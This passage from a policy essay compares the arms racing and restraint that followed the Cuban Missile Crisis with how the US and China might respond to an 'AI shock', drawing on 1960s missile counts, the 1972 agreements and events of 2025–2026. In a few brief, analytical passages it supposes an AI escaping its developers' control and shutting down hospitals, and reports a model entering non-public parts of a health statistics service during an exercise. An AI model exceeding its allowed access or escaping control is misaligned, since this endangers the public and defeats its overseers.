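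Later events make his stated conditions look less important. On 1 July 1968, as countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Johnson announced that the two governments would soon discuss limits on strategic weapons. The Vietnam War was still going on, and Israel still held the territory it had taken in 1967. But the Soviet ICBM force had grown from between 333 and 701 launchers at the time of Glassboro to between 701 and 909, against 1,054 American ones. On the evening of Johnson's announcement, in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, a report for the American network ABC, Downs (1968) attributed the Soviet change of mind to the missiles.

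This is good evidence, but other things had changed too. Johnson had stopped bombing most of North Vietnam, and peace talks had opened in Paris. The United States had also decided to deploy the Sentinel ABM system, and Cameron says American ABMs were Moscow's main concern once the arms talks began. Soviet leaders may have agreed to negotiate partly to stop a weapon they could not easily match.

The talks should have begun in 1968, but that August the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson put them off. Nixon then wanted as many American programs as possible under way before he negotiated. The talks finally opened in November 1969. Norris and Cochran count 1,053 Soviet ICBM launchers and 1,054 American ones at the end of that year. It is partly a coincidence that the talks opened so close to parity, because neither the invasion nor Nixon's delay was related to the number of Soviet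 launchers. Soviet leaders had agreed to talks in principle more than a year earlier, when they were approaching parity but had not reached it.

### What the 1972 agreements limited

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive missile sites. The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, capped the number of ICBM and SLBM launchers.

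| Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers if the country scrapped older launchers | 710 | 950 |
| ABM sites | 2 | 2 |

(Cameron gives 1,056 for the American ICBMs, two more than Norris and Cochran count.)

These were the first agreements to limit any missile in the buildup, and they came when the buildup was nearly over. At the end of 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,547 ICBM launchers, so the ceiling left room for 71 more. The Soviets also had 544 missile tubes on Yankee submarines and were allowed up to 950. To reach that limit they had to scrap 210 older launchers, and they still had 209 of the old R-16s and R-9s, so in effect they could trade their worst ICBMs for modern submarine missiles.

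The delay made the eventual limits much weaker. A freeze in early 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with about 80 ICBMs, and the 1972 ceiling allowed it twenty times as many. Kahan and Long concluded that the two countries had lost many chances for effective limits by the time the talks began, and they called the constraints on offensive weapons minimal. The Interim Agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on a missile. According to Cameron, the Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 MIRVs by the time the agreement expired. In January 1964 the United States had not yet decided to build any, and a freeze that covered the characteristics of missiles might have prevented them.

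American officials also wanted MIRVs left unrestricted, so Soviet refusals were only partly to blame. Maurer argues that the Americans used arms control to compete. Ceilings on launchers stopped the Soviet Union from answering better American missiles with more missiles of its own, while the United States went on adding accurate warheads to the launchers it had. Laird told Nixon that the United States could still stay ahead cheaply under the agreement.

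The ABM Treaty had a similar history, which Maurer traces in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted a twelve-site American ABM system because they thought the United States would always be better at the technology. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard saw that Congress would not pay for all twelve sites, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress would fund. In April 1970 the United States proposed very low limits, and the Soviet side accepted the idea at once. When it later seemed that Congress might pay for more, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet. Soviet negotiators insisted on equality and got it, but the Pentagon secured the right to keep testing at agreed ranges and a clause that let either side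 withdraw.

This is a problem for Sonnenfeldt's theory. He feared that Moscow would sign an agreement on launchers in order to compete in MIRVs and accuracy, which is what Laird was planning for the United States. The Soviets could have done this without a plot, just as the Americans could. These motives don't make the agreements a sham. McNamara had warned that a large American ABM system would provoke the Soviets to build more missiles, and neither country went on to build such a system. Officials could support the treaty because they wanted an advantage or because they wanted stability, and it limited ABMs in either case.

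Soviet leaders probably would not have accepted ceilings on launchers without parity. They clearly did not need it to sign the test ban or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not reduce the American lead and gave Moscow something it wanted. Parity was also not enough to bring limits on warheads, where the United States was ahead and did not want to stop adding more.

### The verdict by measure and date

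Whether racing outweighed restraint depends on what we count and when we stop counting.

| Measure | End of 1963 | End of 1968 | End of 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of war | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |
| Launchers | Racing, mostly American | Racing, mostly Soviet | Racing, then a high ceiling |
| Warheads | Racing, mostly American | Racing, with MIRVs on the way | Racing, led by American MIRVs |
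| Treaties | Restraint, but not on missiles | Restraint, but not on missiles | Restraint, including some missiles |

In December 1963 the crisis appeared to have produced mostly restraint. Within fourteen months of it, the two governments had set up the hot line, banned most nuclear tests and agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The Soviet Union had only 80 ICBMs. The United States had added far more that year, but under a program that predated the crisis.

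By the end of 1968, optimists could cite another treaty, but the Soviet Union had 909 ICBMs and 96 missile tubes on its new submarines. The case that the crisis led to restraint in weapons is weakest at this date, because the Soviet force was growing fast and no agreement limited it. By 1972 the evidence was more mixed. The Soviet Union had more than 2,000 ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles, but it had accepted a ceiling on their number, and both countries had given up large ABM systems.

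The first row of the table is the least certain, because nobody can measure the risk of war, and ten years without another crisis like Cuba could be partly due to luck. A war in 1972 would also have done far more damage to the United States than one in 1962, even if it was less likely.

The table shows what followed the crisis, not all of which the crisis caused. By a rough estimate, the crisis accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of the Soviet missile force of 1969. It contributed more to the hot line and to the greater caution that followed. It probably also brought the test ban forward, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agreements of 1972 had mainly other causes. No one can show that either government gave up any missiles because of Cuba, while the Soviet Union probably built some extra ones. The claim that the crisis produced more racing than restraint is therefore probably right about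 weapons but probably wrong about the risk of war.

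## What the case implies for an AI shock

If the argument from the missile crisis also applies to AI, a sudden and alarming event involving AI would lead rival states to build more AI, faster, whatever agreements they signed. Some people who worry about AI expect the opposite, that an accident or near miss would frighten governments into agreeing on limits they now refuse to discuss.

### The hope that fear would bring agreement

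Part of the case for this hope is historical. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One lesson is that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible. The main evidence is Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 study of the years 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led people to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive. The best known is the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear work.

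*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes how fear could produce an agreement, because governments that believe strongly in a danger will accept controls they would otherwise find too burdensome or intrusive. Finke cites Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, and argues that beliefs like this led governments to accept international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke does not predict that an accident would create the same belief about AI, but anyone who expects an accident to lead to an agreement is assuming it would do something similar.

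The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are both less encouraging than they first look. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States and the Soviet Union, which had come closest to war, did not have to open their own weapons plants to inspectors.

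Some advocates of cooperation are not counting on a shock to bring it about. As its title suggests, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before a crisis.

### Shared danger, display and defeat

Governments would learn different things from different AI shocks. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and shut down hospitals in several countries, it would reveal a shared danger. A model far better than anything the rival had would show one side's lead. A state that had to back down in a confrontation because its AI was worse would suffer a defeat.

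The nuclear age had shocks of different kinds. The Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 was almost purely a shared danger, since no rival gained an advantage in reactors from it. Five months later governments adopted a convention that obliges countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents but does not limit reactors or weapons. Gilpatric's speech of October 1961, by contrast, was a display of American nuclear superiority.

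Both governments saw how close they had come to war over Cuba, but the Soviet Union also suffered a defeat, because it had to ship its missiles home while the United States counted them. The hot line addressed the danger of war but did nothing to make up for the Soviet defeat.

For AI, the 1961 speech may be a better precedent than the crisis. Soviet leaders ordered the R-36 and R-27 missiles within seven months of the speech, before they lost the confrontation over Cuba. The speech was not the only reason, because the United States was also building missiles quickly. But a state evidently does not have to suffer a public defeat before it tries to catch up.

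The two governments may also interpret the same incident differently. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington might see an accident and Beijing an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises a similar warning by Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice.

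### Why a race looks likely

Suppose American AI systems disabled Chinese military networks in a crisis over Taiwan, and China backed down. Its leaders would probably conclude that they had lost because their AI was weaker, and they would have the money and engineers to improve it. They might also want a hot line, or a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, because these would make the next crisis safer without slowing their own work. They could sign such agreements and order new data centres in the same year, much as Khrushchev's government signed the test ban and ordered the UR-100 missile in 1963.

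This reasoning requires only that the loser blames its defeat on its own weakness, that it has the resources to correct that weakness, and that the first agreements on offer do not limit the decisive capability. It does not depend on a vow or on wounded pride.

An accident is different because there may be no weakness to blame. If a system in an American laboratory caused a disaster, Chinese leaders could just be glad it was not theirs. But they might reason that an AI powerful enough to cause a disaster by accident could be used to cause one on purpose, and want such a system themselves.

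The events of 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence about how governments react, although none of them was a defeat.

### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models and that anyone could download. A week later Nvidia, the American company whose chips had trained most leading models, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Like Sputnik, R1 came from the side that was behind and showed that the American lead was smaller than many Americans had thought.

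Much of what the United States did about AI that winter came before the market reacted to DeepSeek, so it can't have been a response to that shock. Some of the Soviet missiles likewise came too early to be a response to the Cuban crisis. The Biden administration announced sweeping new controls on chip exports on 13 January. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on the 20th, and the next day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

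The later measures are better candidates. Within weeks of DeepSeek's release, members of Congress cited it in asking for tighter limits on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier rules. In April the government began to require a licence to sell the chip there, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. The argument in Washington was about how to stay ahead, and whether selling chips to China helped or hurt. The release had revealed no danger common to both countries, so it gave them little reason to discuss limits on both.

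### Mythos and the talks of 2026

In 2026 the display came from the American side, where the AI company Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos, a model with strong abilities in computer security. That August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that China was recommending open AI models to the world while privately fearing this closed one, which it could not access. In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and a model from OpenAI as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

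The minister who wrote this was probably also asking for money. Yet within two weeks his government was making agreements with Washington. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the two sides had held their first talks on AI as part of a round of trade negotiations. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that, after Xi Jinping visited Trump in Washington, the two countries announced a channel for AI-related incidents, a further dialogue in November, and a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

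The channel closely resembles the first agreements after Cuba. Like the hot line, it helps governments talk but sets no limits. It was also less finished than the hot line. EconoTimes reported that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after a warning. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, which would come closer to a real limit. China's public summary did not mention such checks.

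Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. According to Xinhua, a Chinese spokesman had said in September that the United Nations should play the central role. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips.

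The two governments were discussing the dangers of AI while competing over the hardware, as the argument from the missile crisis would predict. But the talks are weak evidence that Mythos had any effect, because Trump and Xi were already trying to improve relations and extend a trade truce, and they might have set up the channel without Mythos.

A minor near miss occurred the same year. EconoTimes reported OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records. Such a small incident is little evidence of how governments would react to a serious one, but the two sides would need a threshold for deciding whether to report events like it.

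### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. On 2 December 2026, three American agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers. As recently as June, the president had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

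Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI gave a partial explanation in a joint statement, which Xinhua summarised for Chinese readers. They said each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and they had told the American government. They were keeping their methods secret and would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of plan.

These discoveries revealed a shared danger and also displayed American capability. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they affect everyone who uses it, including both the Chinese and the Americans. But two American companies knew what the weaknesses were, and so did the American government, whose National Security Agency (NSA) is one of the world's largest codebreaking agencies. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and Chinese officials could reasonably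 suspect it of doing the same with Chinese messages.

In China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu (2026) read the American statements closely, pointed out that they referred to "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural, and concluded that American firms had found more than they had published, probably including something more dangerous. Soviet analysts presumably read Gilpatric's speech in much the same way. Hu's article did not accuse the United States of planning to use the discoveries, and it explained the advice to switch to new encryption, which would protect Chinese users too.

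Another story that week covered Chinese work that predated the American warning. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), a Reuters report, said that Chinese AI models had helped find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposals for new Chinese encryption standards. The researchers published their results on 30 November, two days before the warning, and China had launched the competition for new standards in February 2025. Anyone who saw only the headlines could have thought that the American announcement had started a race.

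The first official responses were mostly defensive and national. Britain's cybersecurity agency repeated the American advice, and eight large American technology companies endorsed it. None of these accounts mentions a warning to Beijing through the channel agreed in September. The two governments may have exchanged one privately, or decided that a mathematical discovery was not an "incident". Still, both countries faced this danger and could reduce it without giving up any AI capability, so cooperation should have been unusually easy.

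### Chips and shortcuts

After 1962 the Soviet Union could overcome its strategic inferiority by building more missiles, because its own factories made every part of the UR-100. China is in a weaker position in AI because the most advanced chips come mainly from American designers, and the United States restricts their sale to China. If Chinese leaders suffered a defeat, they could not respond simply by ordering more of these chips.

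Export controls on chips are the best reason to think that the loser of an AI confrontation might not be able to race, but they are a weaker reason than they seem. DeepSeek built a competitive model despite the controls, and Finke puts the American lead over China at only about seven months. Because of the controls, the loser might also blame its defeat on a lack of chips, and it would then have every reason to spend heavily on making its own.

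A state that cannot catch up quickly may also look for a shortcut, as the Soviet Union did when it put missiles in Cuba. In AI, a shortcut would be stealing a rival's models, smuggling chips, skipping safety tests, or sabotaging the rival's data centres. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring any state from trying to dominate through AI. That threat could also go wrong, as the Cuban deployment did, if a government that was behind took a risk its rival would not tolerate. Denying a rival chips may therefore slow a race while making a confrontation more likely.

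### Counting models

Satellites could photograph a missile silo while workers were still digging it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about which government was ahead.

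American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force for years and then underestimated it, although they could count silos. Estimates of a rival's AI capabilities could easily be further off. A government that feared a hidden lead might build up its own capabilities in response, as the United States did during the missile gap. It would also have trouble checking whether its rival was keeping to a limit.

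Data centres are the part of AI most like a missile silo, because they are large, use a lot of power and take months to build. For this reason many proposals, including the one Finke examines, would limit the computing power used to train a model. But Finke accepts that models would keep improving under such a limit, through better data and algorithms. The 1972 agreement had a similar gap, because it capped launchers, which satellites could count, while the United States kept adding warheads.

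### Months instead of years

The UR-100 took 44 months from decree to first regiment. According to Finke, developers' fastest schedule for building a gigawatt-scale data centre is about 12 months, and they have completed one frontier facility in about four.

An AI buildup could change the balance between rivals before they finish negotiating an agreement. After October 1962 the superpowers took eight months to agree on the hot line and ten to sign the test ban. Soviet forces changed little in that time, so the diplomats were still dealing with roughly the balance they had started with. In AI, a government could build a large data centre while its diplomats were still negotiating, and the whole American lead is shorter than the time it took to agree on the hot line.

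One advantage of short lead times is that outsiders can detect a race sooner. In December 1963, the missile crisis seemed to have produced mostly restraint because the new missiles were still being designed. If an AI shock set off a race, the construction and chip orders would probably be visible within a year.

The speed of AI progress could also make parity less useful as a basis for agreement. Soviet leaders accepted a ceiling on launchers after they had caught up, and the number of launchers then stayed fairly steady. But a lead in AI might change hands within months. Rendall and colleagues list fear of being overtaken among the main dangers of an AI race, and that fear can affect the side that is ahead as much as the side that is behind.

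### Private developers

The Soviet state owned its design bureaus, and Khrushchev could cancel a missile after looking at two of them on a test range. The leading American AI developers are private companies that compete with one another as well as with China, so OpenAI and Anthropic would still have reasons to hurry even if Washington and Beijing settled all their differences.

This difference is easy to exaggerate. The Soviet bureaus also lobbied hard and competed with one another. The American government can restrain companies by law, and it has been heavily involved in how they handle dangerous discoveries, as the cryptography case shows. But private ownership does change how a shock would affect policy. After a disaster at one company, voters and courts could force limits on the whole industry without waiting for China to agree. Rendall and colleagues recommend unilateral safety measures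 as well as cooperation, and a public disaster might make the unilateral measures popular. Khrushchev and Brezhnev faced no similar pressure from voters or courts.

But companies would also resist. Finke expects firms with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition would lift a limit, whether or not the risk had really fallen. They could also use the fear of losing to China as an effective argument against regulation, much as Soviet generals used "Remember Cuba?" to argue their case.

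### When the AI is the danger

The most serious objection to the argument from 1962 is that missiles do not act on their own. A bigger Soviet force was dangerous to Americans, but it was not going to escape Soviet control and attack Moscow. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI adds the danger of losing control to the familiar dangers of losing a race and starting a war. If developers lose control of a system far more intelligent than people, the winner of the race could suffer as much as the loser.

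A leader who believed that nobody knew how to control a powerful AI would be much less inclined to respond to a defeat by rushing to build one, because doing so would add to the danger that had frightened them in the first place. Soviet leaders, by contrast, felt safer when they built missiles. An accident that clearly revealed the danger of rushing could lead to restraint in building AI itself, whereas the Cuban Missile Crisis did not lead to restraint in building missiles.

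For an AI shock to lead to cooperation, leaders in both countries would have to draw the same lesson from it, and they could fail to do so in several ways. They might blame the developer's carelessness and trust their own engineers to do better. They might decide they need powerful AI to defend themselves against other people's dangerous AI. Or they might think better safety methods had solved the problem and move faster. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase overall risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems.

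The two governments would also have to tell each other what had gone wrong. This would be harder than in 1962, when Soviet crews only had to pull back the covers on their missiles. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with other countries on nuclear safety, which found that cooperating on complex technologies requires a great deal of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. An honest account of an AI accident might reveal how a company trained its best model.

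Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If so, it matters a great deal which kind of shock comes first, because an accident might confirm Chinese caution, while a defeat or another display like Mythos might end it.

### Parity and exit

Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which succeeded once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They therefore doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

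This is right about vulnerability, but it would be wrong to say the same of parity. Between 1964 and 1966, while the superpowers were removing the main obstacle to the treaty, the United States had three to five times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union. A state that is behind can sign limits on other countries or on side issues, and will mainly resist limits that keep it behind. China could agree today to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but a freeze on its computing power at current levels would keep it behind, much as the missile freeze that Johnson proposed in January 1964 would have done to the Soviet Union.

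The design of a limit therefore affects whether the side that is behind will accept it. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A follower can accept a common ceiling more easily than a freeze, because a ceiling lets it catch up with the leader. The ABM Treaty likewise set equal limits for both sides. But OpenAI's proposal binds no government, and it came less than two weeks after Trump had spoken against global rules.

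A follower will also ask how an agreement ends. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation and ABM treaties, and found none that specifies when it would lapse altogether. Most specify only how a single country may withdraw. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for raising the limit on computing power. Finke also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

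Finke chose a four-month notice period, about the time it took to build the fastest large data centre, so that members could respond in time if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. But it would do little to reassure the member in second place. With a seven-month lead, the United States could give notice, wait four months and resume training while still ahead. China would want chips and engineers ready for when that happened, and the United States would notice the preparations. By contrast, when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, it had to give six months' notice, and missile defences took years to build.

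A longer notice period would reassure the follower but leave both countries more exposed to an outsider. Finke also warns that developers who expect a limit to expire may spend the meantime preparing for a larger effort. The superpowers did something like this during the five-year agreement on launchers, when each worked on weapons the agreement didn't cover.

### How far one case goes

The Cuban case shows that a large buildup can follow a frightening crisis, but one case is not enough to establish how often this happens. The Baruch Plan and the response to Chernobyl also followed nuclear shocks, and they turned out differently from Cuba and from each other. People may cite the missile crisis because it is the most dramatic example, but it isn't necessarily the most typical.

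The Cuban case is also weaker evidence than it seems that a shock causes a buildup, which is the point that matters most for AI. By the rough estimate given earlier, the crisis accounted for perhaps 15 to 25 per cent of the Soviet missile force of 1969. If an AI shock had an effect of that size, most of the AI development that followed would have happened anyway, but observers would still blame the shock for all of it.

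For AI, it would be harder to tell an arms race from economic investment than it was for missiles. Countries don't build ICBMs for economic growth, but governments and companies want AI for medicine, industry and office work. Hatz finds that this is why scholars generally avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race. A country that doubled its AI spending after a shock might be thinking mainly about productivity.

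Individual leaders mattered in the 1960s too. Khrushchev held back mass deployment until his colleagues removed him, and his successors approved it within months. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That is a poor guarantee, since one of them must eventually leave office. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in September, Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship more durable. If a shock came after a change of leaders, those contacts would be more useful than the friendship between Trump and Xi.

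Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it offers concepts and warnings as well as models to copy. The missile crisis is most useful as a warning against treating a hot line, a summit or a treaty as evidence that the weapons programs have slowed.

### Signs in the first weeks

After the missile crisis, outsiders learned little from what leaders said. Public signs in 1963 led some American officials to expect a much larger Soviet force soon, and others to conclude that Khrushchev had given up trying to win the arms race. After an AI shock, orders, budgets and cancelled plans would be better evidence than speeches.

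| What to watch | Points to racing | Points to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Emergency funds for chips and data centres | A government or company gives up revenue by delaying a model |
| Safety tests | Officials shorten or waive them | Officials require them before training continues |
| Information | Leading projects become military secrets | The country where it happened gives its rival technical details |
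| Computing power | Each side hurries to build more | Each side declares its data centres and admits inspectors |
| Talks | Communication and incidents only | Limits on training or on computing power |

Dates also need checking. A large data centre that opened within four months of a shock would almost certainly have been under construction before it, and a summit that followed might have been scheduled a year in advance.

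Signs from both columns would probably appear together. Governments would open a channel or announce talks within weeks, because doing so requires them to give up little, and would also increase AI funding. If the talks covered only communication, the situation would resemble 1963, and the new channel would be almost no evidence about whether the race was slowing. A better sign of restraint would be a leading developer, or the government behind it, stopping a training run it could have finished and letting its rival verify that it had stopped.
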